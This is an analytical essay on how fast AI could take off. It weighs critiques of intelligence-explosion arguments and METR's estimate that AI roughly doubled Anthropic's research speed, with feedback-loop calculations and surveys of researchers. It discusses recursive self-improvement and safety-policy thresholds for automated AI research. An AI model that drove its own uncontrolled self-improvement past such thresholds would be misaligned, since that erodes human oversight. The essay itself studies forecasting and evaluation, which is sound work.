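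Reinforcement learning also uses computing power inefficiently. A model may take thousands of steps before its answer is graded, and in the simplest version it learns nothing until then. A running estimate of how well the attempt is going would let it learn sooner, as a chess player can learn from losing a piece without waiting for the game to end. Sutskever expects developers to use such estimates, but thinks they would mainly speed up training and wouldn't solve the deeper problem.

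News reports presented the interview as a declaration that scaling was over. Two days after publishing *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025), The Decoder added Sutskever's clarification that current methods would keep improving without stalling, but that "something important" would still be missing. He regards human learning as proof that a better method exists. One possible obstacle is that neurons may do more computing than people think, which would make the brain harder to copy.

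If Sutskever is right, progress might slow for a while and then speed up suddenly. Companies already have enormous data centres, and whoever found the missing method could use them immediately. Such a limit could therefore make a takeoff more abrupt. Christiano worried for the same reason about people suddenly starting to use abilities that had built up unused.

### What greater intelligence can achieve

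Before he criticized training methods, Chollet argued in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture, so nobody can increase it indefinitely by improving the brain alone. MIRI's reply quotes the essay at length. Chollet thought that most human ability lies in books, tools and institutions. He argued that people with exceptionally high IQs don't gain exceptional power over the world, and he expected the same of a superhuman AI. He also argued that science has progressed at a roughly constant rate even though its tools keep improving, because each improvement meets new obstacles.

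One of his arguments relied on a theorem that no method of solving problems beats random guessing on average across all possible problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson called the theorem trivial and its use here "not a promising sign", though he found some valuable criticisms elsewhere in the essay.

Yudkowsky used coin tosses to explain what was wrong. Suppose a coin has an unknown bias and has come up heads $M$ times and tails $N$ times. A rule due to Laplace predicts heads on the next toss with probability

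$$\frac{M+1}{M+N+2}.$$

After 150 heads and 75 tails, Laplace's rule puts the chance of heads on the next flip at about two-thirds. Someone who knew the coin's bias in advance would predict slightly better at first, but Laplace's rule works for any bias. A person can predict well in even more situations, for example by noticing that heads and tails alternate. Some methods are more general than others because the real world has patterns. If every sequence were equally likely, none of these methods would help.

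Yudkowsky also denied that the range of human ability shows how far intelligence can go, because all people have much the same kind of brain. The smartest chimpanzee's failure to build a rocket doesn't show that humans can't reach the Moon. His favourite example was AlphaGo Zero, which started without any human games, played against itself for three days and surpassed everything people had learned about Go. In response to Chollet's claim that brains aren't the bottleneck, he imagined AI researchers who thought a thousand times faster but couldn't speed up their computers to match. He guessed that progress might be 50 times as fast instead of 1,000, which would still be an enormous change.

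Go is a poor model for much of science, however, because its rules are completely known and a computer can simulate it perfectly and play millions of practice games. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* compares AlphaZero, a later version that surpassed every human at chess after three hours of training, with Waymo's self-driving cars. When the post appeared, Waymo had spent about 20 years on development and still didn't offer rides on freeways or in snow, because it had to test each stage on real roads. Yudkowsky accepts that every learner needs some experience of the world but points out that "some" might mean three days or three decades. Neither his essay nor Chollet's includes measurements that would settle how much experience a superhuman AI would need.

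Chollet's limit would gain support if models kept getting better at reasoning in a field but results there stopped improving. For example, if several generations of much more capable AI did not speed up drug discovery, given the same laboratories and budgets, something other than intelligence would be the constraint.

### How quickly society adopts AI

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on their paper, Narayanan divides the process into stages, each with its own speed limit. Researchers develop a method, such as the language model. Companies turn it into products, such as an AI code editor. Some people start using these products, for instance to make simple apps, and eventually everyone adapts how they live and work.

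Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't require AI models to stop improving. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they found it strange that interest in their essay grew after the disappointing launch of GPT-5 in August 2025. They suggested that someone whose expectations for the whole future of AI change because of one product had little evidence for those expectations to begin with.

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote talk at ICML in July, Narayanan (2026) called their framework correct and useful "unless/until there's a discontinuity", though he added that recursive self-improvement wasn't keeping him awake. This exception makes the view more reasonable but less useful for predicting a hard takeoff, since people disagree about whether a discontinuity will happen.

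Some critics accept the slow timetable but object to the word "normal". In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens writes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than people who expect the labour market to be unrecognisable by 2035. But she thinks AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology.

The best test of Narayanan and Kapoor's view is whether better models shorten the delays. If each generation took as long as the last to spread through hospitals, courts and factories, that would support their prediction. technologik, in *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, suspects that many of the barriers will be harder for better AI to overcome than people assume. But AI companies can adopt their own models at once, so slow adoption elsewhere would affect their research mainly by reducing the revenue that pays for it.

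### Earlier claims that AI had hit a wall

In "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" (March 2022), Gary Marcus suggested that larger models might already be close to diminishing returns, and argued that size alone wouldn't give them real understanding or make them trustworthy. His suggestion about diminishing returns has held up badly. GPT-4, released a year later, scored 125.8 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and by September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had reached 167, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). For scale, adjacent versions of Claude can differ by a single point. Marcus's doubts about understanding and trustworthiness are harder to judge. Models still make the kind of mistake Sutskever described, and recent gains owe a lot to new training methods and to tools that run code, so those gains don't prove that size alone was enough.

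In November 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Other outlets reported similar results at other companies. OpenAI released Orion three months later as GPT-4.5, the model that scored about 10% on Chollet's puzzles, so the reports were largely right that larger initial training runs were bringing smaller gains. AI progress continued, however, contrary to what many readers had concluded from the reports. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. When the reports appeared, companies were already moving to reinforcement learning and to models that reason at length before answering.

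A year later, *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) presented two graphs as evidence against an intelligence explosion. One compares research spending with yearly gains on MMLU, a large set of exam-style questions. Spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while the gains fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But the best models were close to the top of the scale by then. GPT-3 scored about 44% in 2020, and several models exceeded 86% by 2024. A smaller gain in points can be a larger improvement, since a rise from 90% to 93.6% removes 36% of a model's errors, compared with 29% for a rise from 44% to 60.1%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test, Sarma and colleagues report scores rising from about 8% for OpenAI's o1 to 37% for Gemini 3 Pro.

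The other graph has a more basic flaw. It shows smooth progress with no sign of acceleration, but El Louadi calculated the line by putting the growth in training compute into a formula from 2020, so it would have been smooth whatever the models had done. His observation that no AI had sustained its own improvement without human direction was reasonable at the time and is compatible with Ball's reading of the evidence a year later.

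Some claims can't be tested yet, so these failures don't count against them. If training compute keeps growing four- to sixfold a year, it will reach 100 times its November 2025 level between the middle of 2028 and early 2029. Sutskever's prediction about such an increase can't be checked directly until then. Narayanan and Kapoor's timetable of decades will take even longer to test. The shortage of data that Reed describes would matter most after AI had automated the easily checked parts of research, so success on those parts can't refute him.

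### Why a ceiling doesn't rule out a hard takeoff

Rapid growth often ends. The world's population grew from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and Thorstad notes that a well-known model from 1960 projected that it would become infinite by 2026. Demographers now expect it to level off at about 11 billion by 2100. He is right that rapid growth today is weak evidence that growth will stay rapid forever. But a hard takeoff only requires growth to continue until AI is far beyond human ability. Yudkowsky calls the assumption that a limit would make AI safe "bounded, therefore harmless", and gives the counterexample of a supernova, whose heat is finite but still destructive.

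An S-shaped curve, also called a logistic curve, shows how this works. Let $A$ be the amount of research AI can do, in multiples of what all human researchers can do, and let $K$ be its ceiling. If growth slows in proportion to how much of the ceiling AI has already reached, then

$$\frac{dA}{dt}=gA\left(1-\frac{A}{K}\right).$$

Suppose AI matches human researchers at the start, so that $A=1$, and would double its output every month if there were no ceiling. After $t$ months,

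$$A(t)=\frac{K}{1+(K-1)\,2^{-t}}.$$

The table gives the results for four ceilings.

| Ceiling, in multiples of human research | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.97 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 8.8 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1,000 | 60 | 804 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 64 | 4,079 | about 944,000 |

All four curves have the same shape and eventually flatten. With a ceiling of 2, growth is already slowing when AI reaches the human level, and AI only doubles the world's research. With a ceiling of 1,000, AI is doing about 800 times as much research as people within a year. Speed also matters, because the same growth would take 60 years if each month in the table were five years.

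The height of the ceiling probably varies between tasks. An ordinary person can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no machine can do better. In Go, people were still far from the best possible play after centuries of study. Nobody knows how much better than humans a machine could become at AI research, and the early part of the curve would reveal little about it. After six months, the curves with ceilings of 1,000 and 1,000,000 differ by only about 6%, which is less than most measures of AI progress could detect.

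Thorstad argues against a version of the singularity in which machines become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He concedes that diminishing returns may not seriously hinder progress that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. A reader could therefore accept his argument and still expect AI to do nearly nine times as much research as all human scientists within six months, as it does in the table with a ceiling of 10.

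## How far AI already speeds up AI research

Those curves start when AI does as much research as all human scientists together, which it had not done by November 2026. Anthropic's researchers were using AI mainly as an assistant. The most detailed evidence on how much this speeds up their work comes from METR's study, which ran from 12 August to 29 October.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people to find out whether Anthropic's models had begun to improve faster, how much of any change AI had caused, and whether some shortage would soon slow progress down. Anthropic showed METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of its training methods and chip use, staff numbers, code output and spending on AI agents, but in a few cases it withheld information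 it considered too sensitive. METR also interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. It took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data.

The public can't read all of the roughly 100 pages METR wrote. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose which of them depended on the removed material.

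### Two years of progress in one

METR compared how fast scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. By this measure, Anthropic's models improved as much in the last year as in the previous two.

The interval covers only the uncertainty within one method of analysis, and other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's overall judgement was therefore less precise than its calculation. It thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Most of the METR staff on the project held this view, though they disagreed about some of the evidence.

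METR's estimate of the acceleration is higher than the 1.7 given in the technical document for Claude Haiku 5.5, an earlier release, because METR included newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Nobody outside Anthropic can use these models. The company finished training three of them between July and October 2026, The Indian Express reports.

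These unreleased models are evidence against one sceptical reading of the public data. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump, at Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise normal progress. A single jump can look like a faster trend. If models normally gain 10 points a year and one model adds an extra 5, that year's gain is 15 points, or 1.5 times the usual rate, but the next year's gain is 10 again. Mowshowitz thinks the unreleased models rule out a single jump because they continue along the steeper line. They make it less likely, but a few months of additional models can't show that the new rate will last.

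A second problem is the starting point. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's early scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. If a low starting rate explained the whole difference, Anthropic's true rate before October 2025 would have been about 36% higher than measured.

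Epoch AI's public index also shows less change in the pace of progress over the past year. Epoch found strong evidence of an earlier acceleration on three of four measures, including its own index and METR's time horizon. The acceleration seems to have come from models that reason at length before answering, which started from a higher level than other models and improved two to three times as fast. But in September 2026 Epoch estimated that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. The pace was only slightly faster between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra thirteen months later, when the best score rose from 150 to 167, or about 16 points a year.

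The public index and METR's result could both be right. The index leaves out unreleased models, and one company can improve faster than the industry's best score if it starts behind. For a claim about AI research in general, though, 1.4 is more relevant than 1.9, and neither figure includes the unreleased models of Anthropic's competitors.

METR gives other reasons why it might have overstated the acceleration. The index concentrates on tasks that are easy to check, and a model can do well on them without being equally useful in practice. In March 2026 METR's *Notes* reported that software maintainers would reject roughly half of the code changes from recent AI agents that had passed a standard test. METR may also have given too little weight to causes other than AI.

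It might instead have understated the acceleration. Some growth rates seemed to have risen again shortly before the study ended, and Anthropic was still automating more research tasks. Growth on the index also seemed to have sometimes lagged behind growth in the models' real-world effects.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, by October 2026. It called this figure substantially uncertain, and thought that other causes probably mattered a good deal in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

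Even taken at face value, the guess implies that AI sped up research by a factor of about 1.7, not 2. If the rate of progress rose from 1 to 2 and AI supplied 80% of the increase, Anthropic would now be progressing at 1.2 without AI, and 2 divided by 1.2 is about 1.7.

METR is confident that Anthropic's training compute didn't start growing faster, so larger training runs aren't the explanation. But Anthropic could have used more chips to run experiments, or to run more copies of its models as research assistants. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster whom Mowshowitz quotes, says that AI companies apply roughly 10,000 times as much computing to their own AI as ordinary users can. That figure is rough, but it matters whether AI is contributing more because each model is better or because the company is paying to run far more of them.

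Anthropic's employees reported much larger gains than METR did. In informal polls in October, users of the company's most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because people struggle to answer such questions accurately, as METR (2026) had noted when discussing one of its own surveys.

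A twelvefold gain for individuals could amount to a twofold gain for the company if researchers have to wait for chips. In the production formula with an elasticity of 0.5, twelve times as much labour with the same computing power gives 1.85 times the output. The company's slower overall progress is therefore not enough to refute the polls, though they may still be unreliable.

After Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain from AI earlier in the year, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, proposed a stricter way to express such claims. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he imagines a trade in which the company loses all its AI assistance, but every technical employee gets four hours of work done in each hour, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. If AI really made the staff four times as productive, Anthropic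 wouldn't care whether it accepted the trade. Greenblatt thought a gain that large very unlikely.

Code output is a more objective measure, but it is hard to convert into research progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its engineers contributed eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argued that the increase still implied that coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's output. Others at METR disagreed, and only Claude had checked the mathematics.

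A simple model shows what the argument depends on. Let $C$ be the amount of code a researcher produces, $N$ the amount of other work, and $a$ the weight of coding in research:

$$\text{output}=C^{a}N^{1-a}$$

In this model, researchers keep dividing their time the same way when coding gets faster, so $N$ doesn't change. Eight times as much code multiplies output by $8^a$, which is 2 if $a$ is one-third and about 2.8 if it is one-half. But Kwa's argument assumes that AI's code is as good and concise as the code people wrote before 2025. If AI needs twice as many lines for the same job, there is only four times as much useful code, and output is multiplied by about 1.6 or 2 instead.

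### Why a doubled rate doesn't sustain itself

METR's study didn't test whether the acceleration was self-sustaining, meaning that progress would keep accelerating if Anthropic stopped adding people and chips. Anthropic's training compute was still growing, even if no faster than before, and this growth contributed to the doubled rate of progress.

METR had expected a large acceleration to be difficult because ideas get harder to find. In Cunningham and colleagues' figures, research effort and software efficiency each tripled every year. At that ratio, effort would have to grow ninefold a year for software to improve twice as fast permanently, and AI would have to supply the extra factor of three every year.

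The strength of the loop follows from a short calculation. Let $h$ be the rate of progress that people and chips would produce without help from AI, and let $k$ be the additional progress that AI contributes for each unit of progress made. The total rate, $g$, is then

$$g=h+kg,\qquad\text{so}\qquad g=\frac{h}{1-k}.$$

This has the same form as the formula for a nuclear pile below its threshold, with people and chips in place of the outside source of neutrons. If AI doubles the rate of progress, $k$ is 0.5. If the company then stopped adding people and chips, each round of improvement would be half the size of the one before, and progress would die away. Progress would sustain itself without them only if $k$ reached 1.

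The next table shows the formula's results for METR's central judgement and both ends of its range, assuming AI supplied 80% of the increase in each case.

| New rate, relative to the old | Rate without AI's contribution | Factor by which AI raises the rate | Strength of the loop, k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.06 | 1.2 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 0.53 |

On these figures, the loop would have to be about two and a half times as strong to sustain itself. Even at the top of METR's range, it would have to be about twice as strong. With Cunningham and colleagues' inputs, which include the fourfold productivity gain Anthropic's staff reported, $k$ is higher, at about 0.56.

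However, the formula assumes that progress has settled at its new rate, which guarantees a $k$ below 1. If the loop had already crossed the threshold, the pace would still be climbing, and "twofold" would describe only the pace in October. METR's hint that some growth rates had risen again makes this possibility harder to dismiss. The calculation could also overstate AI's contribution. If researchers were still learning to use models they already had, part of the acceleration would come from that learning and would end with it. The best test is therefore whether the rate keeps rising over the next year or two, particularly if the growth in computing slows.

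### What Anthropic had reported earlier

Anthropic said in its August 2026 Risk Report, a regular assessment of the dangers from its own models, that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code added to the company's products. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company also said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

The private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the overall factor exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

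The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters mainly because Anthropic's safety policy attaches consequences to a dramatic acceleration of research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models it had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Cotra, who now works at METR, went further after reading the November study and the policy, saying Anthropic seemed to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

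Whether research had crossed the threshold of doubled speed depends partly on whether the threshold counts the total speedup or only the part due to AI. On METR's central figures, research was at least twice as fast as before, but AI's own contribution was a factor of about 1.7. A company that wanted to avoid crossing the threshold could count only AI's contribution, while one that wanted to be cautious could count the total. The uncertainty in both figures is much larger than the difference between them.

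According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also concluded that the public August report understated the acceleration overall. In May, METR (2026) had already found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion, because it relied on a staff survey with too few respondents and poorly framed questions, and because it overlooked the possibility that AI might speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

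### How much research AI can lead

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates what share of the company's AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision, whereas METR measured the speed of progress. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, according to Anthropic's September post on measuring the pace of AI development. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so a change in how leniently they rate one another could affect the trend.

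Even if Claude instantly did the 26% of the work that it leads, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast, because people would do the rest at their old speed. Most of the possible speedup would come from Claude leading the last of the work, which people have found hardest to hand over.

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people choose the research priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) adds that more than half of the agents' successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed human intervention. Agents that need help can still save researchers a lot of time, but a company can't multiply its research staff by running a million copies if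 each copy needs supervision.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on more independent research. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS. The agents did all the engineering. The researchers who had written the papers then judged the agents' results and rejected both. A further run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar result.

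The test matters because the agents carried out the work without trouble but didn't produce research that experts would accept. However, two papers is a very small sample, and the judges had already spent months on their own answers to the same questions, which could have made them harder to satisfy. The models were also older than those in METR's study.

Kirgis and colleagues' result is consistent with a twofold acceleration. METR's interviewees said that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, summarised the study similarly in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that AI couldn't yet, by itself, make the most important contributions to training a model, but that the pace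 could increase further. He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

### Why Naam sees a much weaker loop

In September, Naam estimated that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, which corresponds to a $k$ of 0.1 to 0.2. A loop of that strength would raise the rate of progress by 11% to 25%, compared with about 67% on METR's central figures.

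Under Cunningham and colleagues' method, with their other inputs unchanged, a $k$ of 0.1 to 0.2 means that AI had multiplied research effort by about 1.3 to 1.6 since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, instead of by 4 as Anthropic's staff reported. Naam may have reached his number differently, but his view requires either that AI helps researchers much less than they think or that their additional effort achieves little.

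Naam found some evidence for this in OpenAI's results on real research tasks, which showed no clear improvement even while benchmark scores were rising. METR found its doubling on well-specified tasks and was unsure how far it extended to broader, vaguer ones. The two findings would be consistent if models were rapidly getting better at tasks with clear instructions and answers but not at the rest of research. In that case, the loop would weaken as people ran out of tasks they could specify clearly.

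The November study is still a serious problem for Naam's estimate. He wrote before METR published data on the unreleased models. An AI contribution of 11% to 25% is at or below the bottom of METR's range, so to keep his estimate he would have to reject METR's guess about AI's share or argue that the index overstates progress in the skills that matter for research.

### Progress at a rising price

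A company can speed up its research while getting less progress per dollar. If Anthropic improved its models twice as fast but spent five times as much on experiments and AI agents, each unit of progress would cost 2.5 times as much. The company would need fast-growing revenue or patient investors to keep accelerating, whereas a feedback loop driven by better software could continue on existing chips.

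OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute running AI coders rose a hundredfold in six months, which means the share was at most 1% at the start. It can't keep growing at that rate, because it can't exceed 100%. Part of the recent acceleration may therefore be a one-time gain from moving chips to AI agents. People who expect the acceleration to continue have to assume that better models will replace that gain.

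Outsiders could use revenue to judge whether customers think the additional progress is worth paying for. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In early 2026 it was growing at a rate of eightfold a year.

Todd points out that this might not be an acceleration at any single company. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so the average growth rate rose as Anthropic became a larger part of the total. Suppose one company starts with revenue of 90 and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another starts with 10 and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, although neither company has sped up. The industry would really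 be accelerating if Anthropic kept growing tenfold a year after becoming the largest company, but that is much harder than growing tenfold from a small base.

### Extrapolating to full automation

Mowshowitz thought the METR study confirmed what he already believed. He wrote that, by a naive extrapolation, AI might be able to run all of AI research in less than a year, with no clear bottleneck. He was more surprised that other well-informed people, including METR's staff, had expected so little acceleration.

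Benjamin Todd reached a similar date from Anthropic's data on automation. He calculated that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

Two data points are too few to determine the trend, however. If Claude's share was 1% in February and kept rising by about 25 percentage points every six months, it would reach 50% in February 2027 and 100% a year later. If it followed an S-shaped curve through the same two points, it would pass 50% in October 2026 and reach 99% by about June 2027. It could also level off at 60% if the remaining work required a skill that Claude lacked. In February 2026, Kwa had used a simple eight-parameter model to forecast that 99% of AI research and development would be automated in about 2032.

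METR was more cautious about bottlenecks than Mowshowitz. It saw no evidence that a shortage of data, new methods or computing for training and experiments would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. But its understanding of possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more, and it wasn't confident in its conclusion. In his extrapolation, Mowshowitz treats the lack of an observed bottleneck as a reason to expect none. That would be reasonable if METR could have looked everywhere a bottleneck might appear, but a shortage of research judgement could easily go unnoticed while people still supply that judgement.

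### The missing evidence

Anthropic also removed METR's detailed analysis of the bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check the part of the study that matters most for extrapolation. Brinsa complains that the public got a conclusion without the evidence for it. METR shares some of this concern, and writes that people will have to rely on its judgement far more than they ideally should.

McCandlish accepts that the redactions make the study harder to check, but says the details are commercially sensitive and would show competitors how to go faster, increasing the risks that METR is worried about. His argument depends on whether the removed details would help competitors, which only people who have read them can judge.

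It's hard to tell from Anthropic's financial interests whether any error in its estimates of the acceleration would make them too high or too low. The company was preparing to go public later in November, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, and investors might welcome fast progress. But the August report had understated the acceleration, and a dramatic acceleration could also bring closer government attention.

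More disclosure wouldn't necessarily end the disagreement. METR says much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine them. Mowshowitz wants legislators to see the full report, and supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A second group of outside researchers could also examine the same data under the same secrecy rules. If it independently reached a figure close to METR's 80%, the public would have more reason to trust that number, even without seeing the evidence.

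## How opinions divide across groups of researchers

Most AI researchers have never seen the evidence that Anthropic showed METR. Their opinions on takeoff rest on published results, theory and what they hear from colleagues. Several surveys have collected these opinions, and a few allow comparisons between groups. The answers depend heavily on whom the organisers invited, how they worded the questions and who replied.

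### Four groups in 2012–13

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, compared four groups of experts they had surveyed while Bostrom was writing *Superintelligence*. They invited 549 people, and 170 replied. They defined human-level AI as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Respondents were asked to assume that such a machine would one day exist, and to estimate the chance that AI would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of that machine's arrival, and within thirty.

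| Group | Replies | Median chance within 2 years | Median chance within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 10% | 60% |
| Attendees of two conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 15% | 90% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 5% | 55% |
| The 100 most-cited AI researchers | 29 of 100 | 5% | 50% |

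Attendees of the AGI conferences gave the highest figures on both questions, which is unsurprising because these conferences are for researchers who want the field to pursue general AI directly. But even they thought a takeoff in under two years was unlikely.

The groups disagree largely about whether superintelligence will arrive within thirty years at all. Dividing each group's two-year figure by its thirty-year figure gives a rough chance that superintelligence comes within two years if it comes within thirty. That chance is about 17% for the AGI and philosophy conferences and 9–10% for the other two groups. The AGI attendees therefore differed from the most-cited researchers by a factor of less than two on speed alone, although a ratio of two medians may not match any typical respondent's opinion. The questions also don't separate a three-year takeoff from a twenty-five-year one.

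The combined results make the AGI attendees' views look more widely shared than they were. These attendees received 20% of the invitations but sent 42% of the replies. The overall median probability of superintelligence within thirty years was 75%, well above the median in each of the other three groups. The overall median date for an even chance of human-level AI was 2040, the same as the AGI attendees' date, while the other groups gave 2048 to 2050.

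Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences from which they recruited the philosophy and AGI groups, so those people knew who was asking. About half of the philosophy group and two-thirds of the AGI group replied, compared with 10% of the Greek association and 29% of the most-cited researchers. The last two groups, both technical, are the more useful guide to the wider field, but only 55 of their members replied.

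The results of earlier polls also varied widely with the meeting where they were taken. At a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, about four-fifths of the 123 people who answered thought machines would take more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, or would never do it. Three years later, 21 attendees of an AGI conference estimated when there would be an even chance of AI that could do Nobel-quality research, and their median answer was 2045. The questions differed, but probably not enough to explain the gap.

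### What authors at AI conferences expect

AI Impacts tried to avoid this problem by inviting researchers based on where they had published. In 2016 and 2022 it wrote to authors from two leading machine-learning conferences. In 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 authors from five conferences and one journal, and 15% of them replied.

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report asking respondents how likely an argument for an intelligence explosion was to be broadly correct. The argument was that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, their improvements will accelerate technology, including AI itself, and within five years this loop could make progress more than ten times as fast. The median answer in 2016, 2022 and 2023 was an "even chance", defined as 41–60%.

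Respondents in 2023 also estimated what would happen after machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that global technological progress would become dramatically faster within two years of that point, and an 80% chance within thirty. For AI vastly better than humans at all professions, the figures were 10% and 60%. These are close to the answers of Müller and Bostrom's technical groups a decade earlier, though the 2023 starting point was more demanding.

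The "even chance" applies to an argument that begins by supposing AI does nearly all research, so it isn't a forecast of an explosion. Someone who gave that supposition a 40% chance, and the rest of the argument a 50% chance, would put the overall probability at 20%. Grace and colleagues conclude that the median respondent didn't expect an intelligence explosion but took the possibility seriously.

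The takeoff answers also barely changed while expectations about dates changed a great deal. Between 2022 and 2023, as ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, the year by which respondents gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. The medians on takeoff stayed the same, and differed from 2016 only by a rise from 50% to 60% on one question. Researchers may reasonably have thought that better chatbots revealed little about what would happen after human-level AI. Many may also have never thought much about takeoff and chosen a round number. Only about 10% told AI Impacts that they had thought a great deal about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines.

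AI Impacts published the latest round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, but researchers had answered it in December 2024, so their opinions predate nearly all the evidence about how far AI now speeds up research. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business press, reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses, or about 10%. It analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. AI Impacts thinks the sample contains too few people from frontier companies, which have published less and less at the conferences it draws on. Researchers at those companies are best placed to see any acceleration under way.

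### The effect of wording

In each round, AI Impacts asked about full automation in two ways. It asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same question about every occupation. An occupation is largely a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be close together.

| Year of survey | Respondents | Even chance for every task | Even chance for every occupation |
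|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The gap was 56 years even in the latest round, and AI Impacts doesn't know why. The question about occupations came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and respondents also had to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have reminded them of obstacles they didn't think of when asked about "every task". If so, neither date is very reliable.

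The form of the question also affected the answers. AI Impacts asked half the respondents how many years it would take for an event to reach a given probability, and the other half how probable the event was within a given number of years. In 2023, respondents who supplied years gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every task within 17 years, while the answers of those who supplied probabilities put that point 34 years away. AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, so differences in the researchers' backgrounds can't explain the doubling.

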